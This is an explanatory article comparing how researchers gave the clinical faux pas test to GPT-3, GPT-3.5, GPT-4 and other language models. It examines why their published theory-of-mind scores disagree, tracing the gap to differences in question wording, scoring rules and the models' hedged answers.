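# Faux pas tests of theory of mind in large language models, and why their published scores disagree

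## The faux pas test and how it is given to a language model

The faux pas test is a clinical test of social understanding. The subject hears or reads short stories, half of which contain a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone. The subject then answers questions about what the characters said and knew. In the 1990s, psychologists developed one version for adults with brain damage and another for children, including autistic children. Since 2023, researchers have also given the test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have published conflicting scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (which ran the first ChatGPT in 2022) and its 2023 successor, GPT-4.

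The test targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe, want and feel, and to use that understanding to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists usually test this ability in young children with a false belief story. One character puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, a second character moves the toy to a cupboard, and the child has to say where the first character will look for it when they return. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) puts the age at which neurotypical children come to understand such beliefs at three to five. Faux pas are harder to understand. *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) notes that most clinical tests of theory of mind suit a mental age of four to six, whereas the faux pas test is for children of seven to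 eleven.

### Why a faux pas takes two inferences

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone, made by a speaker who does not know, or has forgotten, the fact that makes it hurtful. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a guest who says, "I like cakes except for apple pie," to hosts who have made the guest an apple pie. The same remark might not have bothered anyone if the hosts had made a cheesecake.

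Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that a reader has to recognise two mental states. The listener feels insulted or hurt, and the speaker does not realise that they should not make the remark. A reader who notices only the hurt will think the guest is rude, while one who notices only that the guest knows nothing about the pie has no reason to think that anything went wrong. The stories mostly leave the reader to infer both mental states.

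People can notice that a remark is hurtful without realizing that the speaker made a mistake. Banerjee and Watling (2005) gave a computer version of the test to 308 children, who did well at spotting hurt feelings but found it harder to see that the insult was unintentional and that the speaker had not known something. Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)*, quote a patient with a brain injury who similarly saw an insult but missed the mistake behind it. In the story, a man in a restaurant mistakes another customer for a member of staff and asks him to mop up some spilled coffee. The patient said the man "basically went up to an equal and said, 'On your knees, boy.'"

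### Jill's curtains

In one story from the children's version, Jill has just moved house and buys curtains with her mother. She has just put them up when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom.

*Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) pairs each faux pas story with a control story with a similar plot but no faux pas. In the control story for Jill's curtains, Michelle buys a rug for her new bedroom and her best friend Samantha remarks, "Oh, your new rug is just like my new one." The experimenter asks four questions about each story.

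| Question | Expected answer, Jill's curtains | Expected answer, Michelle's rug |
|---|---|---|
| Detection question: did anyone in the story make a remark they should not have made? | Yes | No |
| Identification question: "What did they say that they should not have said?" | That the curtains are horrible and Jill should replace them | None: the experimenter skips the question after a "no" |
| Comprehension question: what had Jill (or Michelle) just bought? | Curtains | A rug |
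| Belief question: did Lisa (or Samantha) know that the curtains (or the rug) were new? | No | Yes |

The identification question confirms that a child who answered "yes" has the right remark in mind. The comprehension question is a factual check, there so that nobody mistakes inattention or weak language for a lack of social understanding. (Holl-Etten and colleagues sometimes use the name "comprehension question" for the belief question, which makes their account of earlier work harder to follow.)

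The belief question distinguishes a faux pas from a deliberate insult, and is the question that matters most in the dispute about language models. The story does not state that Lisa did not know the curtains were new, but the expected answer is "no" because a best friend who knew that Jill had just chosen them would be unlikely to make the remark. In every faux pas story, the expected answers are "yes" to the detection question and "no" to the belief question. In the control stories, the detection answer is always "no" and the belief answer varies. In one, Samantha knows that the rug is new, while in another, a girl who arrives late to class does not know that a classmate is seriously ill.

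### The adult test and the children's test

Valerie Stone, Simon Baron-Cohen and Robert Knight published the adult test in the 1998 paper *Frontal Lobe Contributions to Theory of Mind*. They gave it to patients with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Those with damage on both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region just above the eyes, did well on simpler false belief tests but had trouble recognising a faux pas.

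The manual for this version contains ten faux pas stories and ten control stories, shuffled into one fixed order. The experimenter reads each story aloud while the participant follows on paper and may look back at it. Eight questions follow:

1. Did anyone say something they shouldn't have said, or something awkward? (detection)
2. Who said it? (identification, with "who" in place of the children's "what")
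3. Why shouldn't they have said it, or why was it awkward?
4. Why does the participant think they said it? (intention)
5. Did the speaker know or realise the key fact? (belief)
6. How did the other character feel? (empathy)
7. and 8. Two factual questions about the story (comprehension)

A participant who answers "no" to the first question goes straight to the last two.

Stone and Baron-Cohen advise against reporting only an overall score. They give one point for each correct answer (point-per-question scoring), after excluding every story on which the participant got a comprehension question wrong. They then calculate a separate ratio for each ability. For detection, they divide the number of correct answers to questions 1 and 2 across all twenty stories by the number of correct comprehension answers. A participant who correctly answers "no" to question 1 on a control story also gets the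 point for question 2, because there is no faux pas to identify. A perfect participant scores (20 + 20) / (20 + 20) = 1.

The manual uses the same denominator for the other ratios, although only one question per story counts toward each numerator. A participant who answers every question correctly would therefore score 20/40, or 0.5, on intentions or belief rather than the manual's perfect score of 1.0, so anyone using the formula has to correct it first.

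Scoring also depends heavily on the marker's judgement. Any reasonable answer to the "why" questions is accepted, even if it doesn't mention what the speaker knew, and the test developers' general advice is to "use common sense". However, a participant who answers "I don't know" when asked why the speaker said it scores zero. In the developers' experience, the intention question is the most sensitive to traumatic brain injury, and even severely injured patients who miss it get the empathy question right.

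The children's test followed in 1999. It too has ten faux pas stories and ten control stories, which the experimenter plays to the child in random order. One page of its manual contains two scoring rules. The first gives a point for each question answered correctly. The second, explained more fully, gives one point per story, and only if the child answers every question about it correctly. Shapira and colleagues and Strachan and colleagues both treat this stricter rule, all-questions scoring, as the original. It also applies to control stories, so a child who correctly sees no faux pas but gets the belief question wrong scores zero for that story.

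Shapira and colleagues report that in the 1999 study, typically developing children aged nine to eleven averaged 8.2 out of 10 on the faux pas stories, with a standard deviation of 1.56. Children with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism scored lower.

Papers mix the two tests up because they share a name and two authors, and each of the ten faux pas stories in one has a counterpart in the other. The adult manual also describes the adult test as roughly based on the children's, although the adult test's paper came out a year earlier. But the counterparts differ in their details. In the adult version of one story, Jill shows Lisa round her new flat and asks how she likes the bedroom before Lisa calls the curtains horrible. The belief question is also different in the adult version, which asks, "Did Lisa know who had bought the curtains?" In their discussion, Holl-Etten and colleagues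 write as if Strachan and colleagues had used the English adult test, with four questions plus a control question, but Strachan and colleagues had used the children's stories, with four questions in all.

Researchers who work with human subjects have not agreed on a correct scoring method either, according to *Identification of the optimal scoring algorithm*, a preprint that compares several methods on a multiple-choice version of the test.

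### Giving the test to a model

To give the faux pas test to a language model, researchers have to turn the stories, the questions and the rules for when to ask each question into text, send that text to the model and score its answers. Three studies of OpenAI's models did this in very different ways.

| | Shapira and colleagues | Strachan and colleagues | Holl-Etten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
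| OpenAI models | GPT-3, ChatGPT | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
| Version | Children's | Children's | Adult, in English and German |
| Faux pas stories | 10 | 10 published, 5 new | 10, one later dropped |
| Control stories | 10 | None in the main test | 10 |
| Answer format | Forced, for the full test | Free | Free, with an instruction to choose one answer |
| Runs | 1 | 15 per model | 10 per model and language |
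| Rule for a correct story | All questions right | Belief question right | No pass mark: up to 6 points |

The published faux pas stories have been on the internet for years, so a model's training text may include them and discussions of them. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote five new stories patterned on the published ones. Holl-Etten and colleagues ran the test in German partly for the same reason, using Anika Ströbele's translation, one of several on the Autism Research Centre's *Faux Pas Test (Adult)* page. A smaller drawback of copying the published items word for word is that it also copies their mistakes. In one control story, Simon gives Robert a toy car, but the belief question asks whether Simon knew that Robert had given it to him. Shapira and colleagues reproduce the question unchanged, with "yes" as the expected answer.

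The **preamble** is the text before the story. Shapira and colleagues mostly sent only the story and a question, without a preamble. Strachan and colleagues put the same preamble before every item. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe it as only a notice that a person would say or do something at the end of the story and that a question would follow. In their own preamble, Holl-Etten and colleagues instructed GPT to decide on the single most likely answer, to be brief and precise, and to put itself in the characters' shoes, because in pilot runs it had rambled and offered several possibilities at once.

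Strachan and colleagues sent the story and all four questions in one message, so they could not follow the clinical practice of skipping the identification question after a "no". Shapira and colleagues sent one question at a time, which would have allowed the skip, but they asked the identification question for control stories too. A model that had correctly found nothing wrong with Samantha's remark still had to say what she should not have said, whereas a child who gave the same answer would not be asked.

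A chatbot processes the whole conversation each time it replies, and a new chat starts blank. A researcher can run the entire test in one chat, as a clinician does in one sitting, or open a new chat for each story so that no answer can influence the next. In their main test, Strachan and colleagues used one chat per session for all fifteen stories, in a set order, with the published stories first and the new ones last.

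A model that can answer freely may reply to the belief question with a paragraph that ends in a non-committal answer, such as "it is unclear from the story". Neither clinical manual explains how to mark such a reply. Forced choice avoids this problem, and Banerjee and Watling had already used forced-choice questions with children in their computer version of the test. Shapira and colleagues first tried the detection question with free answers. For the full test, they added an instruction to answer the detection and belief questions with only "Yes" or "No" and to choose the most probable answer if in doubt. For the identification question, they allowed only a quotation from the story.

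Chatbots normally choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Shapira and colleagues kept each model's first answer and used low-randomness settings where they could, but had to accept the website's defaults for ChatGPT. Strachan and colleagues collected fifteen sessions per model, treated each as an independent observation, and compared the scores with those of 51 human adults who typed their answers into an online survey. Fifteen sessions with GPT-4 are only loosely analogous to fifteen human participants, because they sample the variability of one system.

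Researchers can question a model through its public chat website or through a programming interface, which lets a script send the questions. Strachan and colleagues used the website for the GPT models in April 2023. GPT-4 accepted only 25 messages every three hours at the time, and one experimenter typed in all of its tests. Holl-Etten and colleagues used a script to collect answers in November 2023 but published in 2026. Their GPT-4 results are therefore only about seven months newer than those of Strachan and colleagues, although the papers were published two years apart.

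People marked the answers in all three studies. In the first, two of its authors, a language-processing researcher and a clinical psychologist, marked them using the all-questions rule from the children's manual. They agreed on 82 to 100% of answers and settled the rest by discussion.

In Strachan and colleagues' study, five experimenters marked the answers, with an initial agreement of over 95% across the battery of tests. The team departed from the manual after looking at their human data. Several people had answered "no" to the detection question because they did not want to blame a speaker who had forgotten something, and the original rule would have given them no point for the story. The main analysis therefore used belief-only scoring, in which a story earned a point only if the answer to the belief question was "no", regardless of the answers to the other three questions. A supplementary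 analysis applied the original rule.

The two raters in the third study gave one point per question, as in the adult manual, but only if the model detected the faux pas. It could then earn a point for each of the first six questions, for a maximum of 60 over the ten faux pas stories. A technical error left the restaurant story out of the results, which lowered the maximum to 54. The raters counted words such as "maybe" separately, so a hedged answer could still earn its point.

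## The first reading: the models fail the test

Shapira and colleagues wanted a harder test than those researchers had already tried on language models. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues had tested GPT-3 separately on working out people's motives and reactions and on keeping track of who believes what. GPT-3 struggled with both, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, seemed to do better. Understanding a faux pas story requires both skills at once. Shapira and colleagues gave the test to 14 models and concluded that all of them failed.

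The oldest of the 14 models was GPT-2, from 2019, and the newest was ChatGPT. The others were GPT-3, the open model GPT-J, five sizes of Google's T5 and five sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained further to follow instructions. Each model gave 80 answers, four for each of the 20 stories. The language researcher marked the answers first and wrote simple guidelines, which the clinical psychologist then used to mark the same answers.

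### Scores on the full test

The table gives the results for the four best models. Each tenth is one story.

| Model and stories | Detection | Identification | Comprehension | Belief | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, faux pas | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT, control | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3, faux pas | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3, control | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
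| Flan-T5-xxl, faux pas | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, control | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-xl, faux pas | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flan-T5-xl, control | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Two Flan-T5 models had the best score on the faux pas stories, 0.4. ChatGPT scored 0.3, and eight of the 14 models got no stories right. The typically developing children in the 1999 study averaged 0.82, about 2.7 standard deviations above the best models and 3.3 above ChatGPT.

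The comprehension scores are a large part of the case against the models. All four models in the table answered every comprehension question about the faux pas stories correctly, so they had the facts right. Their errors were about whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have and what the speaker knew.

ChatGPT's score of 0.3 looks low next to accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7, but it follows from them. If mistakes on one question are independent of mistakes on the others, the chance of getting a whole story right is the product of the four accuracies:

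0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.294

All-questions scoring favors models whose mistakes fall on fewer stories. ChatGPT gave ten wrong answers (four on detection, three on identification and three on belief), spread across seven stories. Flan-T5-xxl gave eleven wrong answers but scored higher than ChatGPT because its mistakes fell on only six stories.

The same strict rule applied to the children. A child whose mistakes are independent has to answer each of the four questions correctly about 95% of the time to average 0.82. ChatGPT averaged 75% across the four questions.

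ChatGPT did much better on the control stories, scoring 0.9. It correctly answered "no" to the detection question for all ten, but it also answered "no" for four of the ten stories that did contain a faux pas. Flan-T5-large detected nine of the ten faux pas and T5-11b detected eight, but both scored zero on detection in the control stories. This suggests response bias, a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the story.

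Each model took the test only once, and Shapira and colleagues warn that ten stories are too few for a statistically significant ranking of the models, though enough to signal that a system is struggling. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three stories out of ten, and from about 12% to 74% for four out of ten. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the scores don't show that Flan-T5-xxl is better than ChatGPT. Both intervals do fall below the children's 82%.

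### The ELIZA effect

Before the full test, the models had given free answers to the detection question. These answers had worried Shapira and colleagues because of the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies sound intelligent. The effect is named after ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist.

To measure part of the effect, they judged each model's 20 replies on five separate points. This time the clinical psychologist marked first.

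| Mark | What earned it | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer appears somewhere, even beside wrong statements | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Coherent | The reply is grammatical, finished and on topic | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Persuasive | It goes beyond yes or no, with relevant details or a wrong but logical argument | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Equivocal | It avoids a decision, for example with "difficult to say for sure" | 20 | 0 | 0 |
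| Personifying | It uses human turns of phrase, such as "I think" | 20 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT's replies contained the right answer for 18 of the 20 stories, but all 20 were equivocal. Some gave both the right answer and the wrong one and argued persuasively without settling on either, so a marker who hopes to find the right answer will find it. Even a wrong reply could seem insightful. In one story, Richard tells James that he never liked the toy airplane James has just dropped, forgetting that James gave it to him. ChatGPT got the detection question wrong but brought up relevant details of the story.

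Shapira and colleagues therefore switched to forced answers for the full test. A bare "yes" or "no" leaves nothing to over-interpret, and a program can mark it, whereas having experts mark free answers is expensive.

They also concluded that many of the models' answers seemed correct only because of how readers interpreted them. Their numbers support this only weakly for ChatGPT. It got the detection question right for 18 of the 20 stories with free answers and 16 with forced answers (a later section covers the effect of the wording). Most of the drop from 18 out of 20 to a final score of 0.3 came from adding the other questions and requiring every answer to be right. The ELIZA marking is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers only seemed correct, and better evidence that free answers are hard to score.

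### Questions with a false presupposition

The question "What did they say that they should not have said?" presupposes that someone said something wrong. In a control story nobody did, so the only good answer is to reject the question. Every model except ChatGPT scored zero, either quoting an arbitrary line from the story or making something up. GPT-3 contradicted itself on all ten control stories by doing this right after answering "no" to the detection question.

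ChatGPT replied that nothing inappropriate seemed to have happened. Shapira and colleagues later traced ChatGPT's advantage to the chat history, which had kept its answers consistent. They also point out that the weakness is not specific to social stories. Question-answering researchers had already found that models have trouble with false presuppositions, as in "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?"

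This failure explains all the zeros in the last column for control stories, and those zeros are the least convincing numbers in the study. Clinicians skip the identification question after a "no" and score the control story on the other three answers. Under that rule, GPT-3 would have scored 0.7 instead of 0.0, because it missed three belief questions and no detection or comprehension questions. Flan-T5-xxl would have scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

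In the faux pas stories, the same question gives models a hint by implying that someone made an offending remark. ChatGPT detected six faux pas but identified seven, so in at least one story it answered "no" to the detection question and then quoted the remark when asked the next one. Flan-T5-xl did this in at least four stories. The hint could not raise their final scores, because a model failed any story in which it answered the detection question incorrectly.

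### Writing a faux pas

In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the two largest Flan-T5 models to write ten faux pas stories and ten control stories each. The instructions defined a faux pas, included two published stories of each kind, and required the faux pas to happen because a character did not know or remember something.

ChatGPT wrote eight stories with a faux pas, but all eight spelled out what the reader is supposed to infer. In one, Clair tells a dinner party about the most annoying person she has ever met, "not realizing that the woman was one of the guests". When the researchers asked for a version that left this implicit, ChatGPT either returned the story unchanged or removed the explanation without adding another clue, so the reader could no longer tell that the woman was in the room.

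GPT-3 wrote coherent stories, but none contained a faux pas. In one attempt, Sara tells her friend Emily not to worry about the price of a dress because Emily's parents are rich, and Emily is embarrassed because she had forgotten that they were. The story has a tactless remark and a forgotten fact, but the listener is the one who forgot, and people don't usually forget that their parents are rich. Flan-T5-xxl wrote 12 coherent texts, but none was a usable story of either kind. Flan-T5-xl wrote no coherent texts.

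The control stories from ChatGPT and GPT-3 were too easy as well. The published controls contain remarks that could at first be mistaken for a faux pas, but in ChatGPT's counterpart to the dinner party, Clair just says that the woman was very helpful.

These results fit the low test scores, but they are weaker evidence about social understanding. It takes writing skill to leave the key fact unstated and still let the reader work it out, and the experiment had no human writers for comparison.

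### GPT-4 and the 44 stories

The first study did not include GPT-4. Natalie Shapira, Yoav Goldberg and six colleagues tested it in a larger project, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. The project ran 15 models on six sets of questions about theory of mind and social reasoning. One set, FauxPas-EAI, has 22 faux pas stories and 22 control stories, with four questions per story, or 176 questions in all. Experts wrote most of the stories and corrected a small number that ChatGPT had drafted.

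The paper's example involves a more adult situation than Jill's curtains. Jeff finishes a job interview and sinks into a couch in the lobby. His interviewers, Sarah and Tim, come out as Sarah is saying that he asked for 179K, could have asked for much more, and should quickly get an offer for that amount. Tim notices Jeff and says, "Oh, goodbye." The belief question is whether Sarah knew that Jeff was sitting in the lobby.

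The researchers used fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023. They again restricted answers to "yes" or "no" where the question allowed it, and set the randomness to zero. For each model, the appendix gives the share of individual questions answered correctly and the share of stories for which all four answers were correct.

| | Questions right | Whole stories right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 27% |
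| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 25% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 68% | 18% |
| Commonest-answer baseline | 55% | 30% |

The baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer in the dataset without reading the story. GPT-4 did best of the 15 models but still scored below the baseline on whole stories. Shapira and colleagues cite this as one of their main signs that GPT-4 lacks a robust theory of mind.

The comparison is fragile. With 44 stories, 27% is 12 stories and 30% is 13, so GPT-4 fell one story short of the baseline and beat GPT-3.5 by one. On individual questions, GPT-4 was 19 percentage points above the baseline. It is also unclear what the 30% represents. No single answer could get a whole story right, because the answer to the comprehension question changes with each story ("Jeff", in the interview story), so the baseline must follow some looser rule that the paper does not explain.

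GPT-4's two scores come from the same answers. It answered 74% of the questions correctly but passed only 27% of the stories, because one mistake on any of a story's four questions fails the whole story. If mistakes were independent, 74% accuracy per question would give 0.74⁴, or about 30% of stories, which is close to the actual result. GPT-4 also scored 79% on a set of questions about motives and reactions and 70% on a set about beliefs, the two skills that a faux pas story combines. Its 74% is in line with those scores, so faux pas stories gave it no unusual trouble when each question was scored separately.

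Later work has sometimes cited only the higher score. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite "Shapira et al. (2023)" for accuracies of 73% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for GPT-4, and present their own results as an improvement. Their reference list confirms that these figures come from *Clever Hans*, not from the faux pas paper of the same year, which has no GPT-4 results. The figures are scores for individual questions, and Shapira and colleagues counted GPT-4 as failing despite its 74%.

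Shapira and colleagues hold that a model that fails even one theory of mind task does not have theory of mind in general, and that passing one proves little because the model might have used a shortcut. This standard is demanding, since a typical five-year-old, who passes a false belief test but is too young for the faux pas test, would not meet it either. Their conclusion is milder than their standard, since they find that models have some theory of mind abilities, but not reliably.

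They also return to equivocal answers, arguing that developers train newer models to hedge and to offer several possible answers. A model can then give a good reason for each answer without choosing one, and a reader who already expects success will notice only the right one. They therefore favour forced answers and automatic marking. The conference version, by Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), has the same faux pas scores but concedes that any question that calls for judgement is partly ambiguous, and that the models might have done better with clearer questions. The researchers kept the clinical wording anyway, because they wanted models to understand the language used with people.

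## The second reading: GPT-4 makes the inference but does not commit to it

Strachan and colleagues changed the clinical wording. When they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know the key fact, GPT-4's score rose from well below the human level to perfect. They conclude that GPT-4 could already make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

### GPT-4's one poor result

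The faux pas test was one of five that the team gave to the models and to 250 people, about 50 per test. The others were a false belief test, an irony test, a hinting test (in which a character's remark implies a request) and the "strange stories", which ask why a character says something that isn't literally true. The table gives each model's typical difference from the human score, on a scale where full marks are 1.00.

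| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, like people | Near-perfect, like people |
| Irony | 0.00 (better) | −0.17 (worse) |
| Hinting | 0.00 (better) | 0.00 (no clear difference) |
| Strange stories | +0.13 (better) | −0.06 (no clear difference) |
| Faux pas | −0.40 (worse) | −0.80 (worse) |

On irony and hints, GPT-4 did significantly better than people overall, although its typical advantage was zero because many people also got full marks. On the ten published faux pas stories, a typical GPT-4 session got four fewer right than a typical person, and a GPT-3.5 session got eight fewer.

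The article's text gives these differences but not the underlying scores. The human score can be worked out from the results of a third model, Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which got all ten stories right in 14 of its 15 sessions and scored 0.10 above people. That puts people at about 90%, GPT-4 at about 50% and GPT-3.5 at about 10%.

Holl-Etten and colleagues quote a different figure for GPT-4, 60%, without explaining how they got it. It seems too high given the number of wrong answers. The two GPT models answered the belief question 450 times (two models, 15 sessions each, 15 stories per session). The team puts the number of errors at 349 in *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's file of reviews and replies. That leaves 101 correct answers. Even if GPT-4 gave all of them, its average over all 15 stories would be 101/225, or 45%, and GPT-3.5 must have given a few of them.

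The 60% is unlikely to be GPT-4's average on the published stories alone. That would require it to have got at most 15% of the new stories right, and the team found no significant difference between its scores on the two sets. The 60% could still be its median on the published stories. "Somewhat less than half" is a safer summary of GPT-4's performance.

GPT-3.5 did badly on every published story except one. The exception may be a story about a writing competition, in which Alice says she is sorry about Emma's entry before Emma has heard the results. The belief question asks whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. Alice didn't realise this when she spoke, but she seems to by the end, so Strachan and colleagues accepted "yes" as well as "no" for this story only. Accepting either answer would also explain why GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on the new stories, which might otherwise suggest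 that it had memorised the published ones.

### Nearly all the errors were non-committal

Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt the listener, and sometimes explained why. They made mistakes on the belief question. When asked whether Lisa knew that Jill's curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that this was "unclear from the story". Only two of the 349 wrong answers were that the speaker did know. The rest were non-committal, and the human participants almost never answered that way.

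The models were therefore not mistaking the faux pas for deliberate insults. The errors are also evidence against a simple bias towards answering "yes". One reviewer had asked GPT-4 the detection question 15 times without a story, allowing only "yes" or "no", and it nearly always answered "yes". The team replied that such a bias would have produced errors of the form "yes, she knew", and there were only two.

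However, GPT-4's caution was uneven. It answered the belief question correctly every time for a few stories and did poorly on others, while human scores varied much less between stories. If GPT-4 had never gone beyond the text, its score would have been lower on every story.

### Three hypotheses

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the non-committal answers and worked out what each predicted for a question about likelihood.

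| Hypothesis | What goes wrong | Prediction for the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of inference | The model does not work out that the speaker was unaware of the key fact | It will not offer the speaker's ignorance as a plausible explanation |
| Buridan's ass | The model comes up with the right explanation but does not rank it above the others | It will present several explanations as equally plausible |
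| Hyperconservatism | The model ranks the right explanation first but does not commit to it | It will answer that the speaker probably did not know |

A model could fail to make the inference because the story about Jill's curtains doesn't mention that it is unkind to call a friend's new curtains horrible. Without that kind of social knowledge, a model could not infer from Lisa's remark what she knew.

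The hypothesis is named after Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. Some of the models' answers fit this hypothesis, suggesting that the speaker might not have known, or might have known and been giving an opinion.

According to the hyperconservatism hypothesis, the models don't commit to the inference because of how OpenAI trained them. Developers train chatbots not to assert what their sources don't support, so that they don't make things up, and the story never states that Lisa did not know. Strachan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models had become more reluctant over time to answer questions about opinions. One reviewer was more definite, attributing the problem to "safety fine-tuning" and saying it lay more with ChatGPT than with GPT-4 itself. The study can't show whether this is right, because it did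 not include a version of GPT-4 without this training.

### The likelihood version

In April and May 2023, the team ran the faux pas test again with a new belief question. The original asked whether Richard remembered that James had given him the toy aeroplane, while the new one began, "Is it more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember". Each model again took the test in 15 sessions of 15 stories.

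The team also changed the scoring. A correct answer earned two points. If a model recognised that someone had said something they shouldn't have, but then answered the likelihood question wrongly or would not choose, the experimenter asked for the most likely explanation of the remark. A correct answer to this follow-up earned one point, and a wrong answer earned none. The team converted the points to a proportion of the maximum.

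All 225 of GPT-4's answers were correct without a follow-up. GPT-3.5 needed the follow-up for about 3% of stories and failed about 9%, or roughly 20 of its 225 answers, for a score of about 0.9. Its most common failure was a new one, not recognising that the remark was offensive. Belief-only scoring in the main test did not count this error on the detection question, so the old and new scores are not exactly comparable. But small differences in marking can't account for a rise from about 0.1 to about 0.9.

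No people took the likelihood version, so there is no human score to set beside GPT-4's.

These results count against the Buridan's ass hypothesis, since GPT-4 never treated the two possibilities as equally likely. They also count against a failure of inference, but less than they first appear to, because the new question names the right answer as one of two options. A model that could not have come up with that answer might still pick it. Luck is very unlikely to explain the results, since the chance of guessing all 15 answers correctly in even one session is 1 in 32,768. But a model that always preferred "did not know" would get full marks, because that is the right answer to every story. The team later tested for such a preference with stories in which the speaker probably did know, and GPT-4's answers changed with the story.

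Shapira and colleagues had also told their models to choose the most probable answer if in doubt, and ChatGPT correctly answered seven of the ten belief questions about faux pas stories. In both studies, OpenAI's models usually gave the right answer when pushed to choose.

### Right answers with circular reasons

The models often added explanations without being asked. While marking the likelihood version, Strachan and colleagues noticed that many of these explanations were poor, and they sorted the correct answers into four kinds.

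A full explanation goes beyond the story to consider what would have happened otherwise, such as that Alice would have been more careful if she had realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. An event explanation relies on facts in the story, such as that Becky missed the news that Simon was ill because she arrived late to class. Some answers gave no explanation, or repeated details that explained nothing. The remaining answers were circular, such as that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made her comment "without realizing that Jill had just purchased them".

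Circular explanations were the most common kind of elaboration from both models. Explanations that restated events from the story were second most common, and full explanations were rare. GPT-4's perfect score therefore includes many answers that only restate their conclusion as the reason.

This weakens the claim that GPT-4 reasoned its way to each answer, but does not refute it. The question required only a choice, and without a human comparison group we cannot know how many people would have given equally circular reasons. In the published examples, GPT-4 also gives its answer before its reason. A language model writes its text in order, so the stated reason cannot have helped to produce the answer. A bad reason may therefore show only that the model is poor at explaining a correct choice. Even a good reason would not have proved that the model chose on that basis.

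### If GPT-4 is so cautious, why does it understand hints?

A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour pointed out that understanding hints also requires a listener to go beyond the words. Someone who says "it's hot in here" may want a window opened without asking for it. If GPT-4 avoided conclusions that a text does not state, it should fail the hinting test as well as the faux pas test, but it did better than people on the hinting test.

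The team replied that the two tests require different things. The hinting test calls for speculation, and a model can respond with open-ended text, which language models are good at producing. The faux pas test also calls for speculation, but the model must then use it to commit to a conclusion. The team compared this with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 had difficulty turning its speculation about characters' mental states into a plan of action.

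The reply is reasonable for hints, but it fits the irony test less well. That test asked whether a speaker believed what they had just said. Like the belief question, it calls for a yes or no about a mental state, yet GPT-4 did better than people on it, so this kind of question is evidently not enough to make GPT-4 hedge.

The caution hypothesis could still hold if GPT-4 needed stronger evidence than people do before it would say yes or no. Someone who praises the weather in a downpour plainly doesn't mean it, but readers have to infer that Lisa didn't know about the curtains from how a best friend would normally behave. A higher threshold for evidence would also explain why GPT-4 always answered correctly on some faux pas stories and hedged on others. But nobody has measured how strongly each story supports its answer, so this remains a guess.

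GPT-4 may not be reliably good at hints either. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe another study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 67% on the hinting test, compared with about 80% for neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 scored 40 to 45%. It usually offered several interpretations, often including the right one, and sometimes said it was unsure. When the researchers gave it extra cues or asked directly about the character's intentions, its score rose to between 60 and 80%. This closely resembles the faux pas results and suggests that the reviewer's contrast between the two tests depends partly on how researchers run them.

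### Did the new question reveal an inference or prompt one?

"It is unclear whether Lisa knew" and "Lisa probably did not know" are compatible, because the first is about what the story establishes and the second is about what is likely. GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood version shows what it concluded when asked which was more likely, but not that it had already reached that conclusion when it gave its non-committal answers to the original question.

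Strachan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether GPT-4 had already made the inference when it answered the original question. Under their hyperconservatism hypothesis, the models identify the most likely explanation but do not commit to it. In their discussion, however, they write that GPT models "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty". If so, GPT-4 had not yet drawn the conclusion, and the new wording prompted it to.

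The original answers slightly favour the second account. If GPT-4 had reached the right conclusion but withheld it, its answers might have hinted at it, for example by remarking that Lisa may not have known. But when the team rescored the answers to give credit for any that mentioned this possibility, the scores barely rose, so most of the non-committal answers evidently gave no hint of the right explanation. The rescoring can't rule out the first account, because a model could reach a conclusion without writing any of it down.

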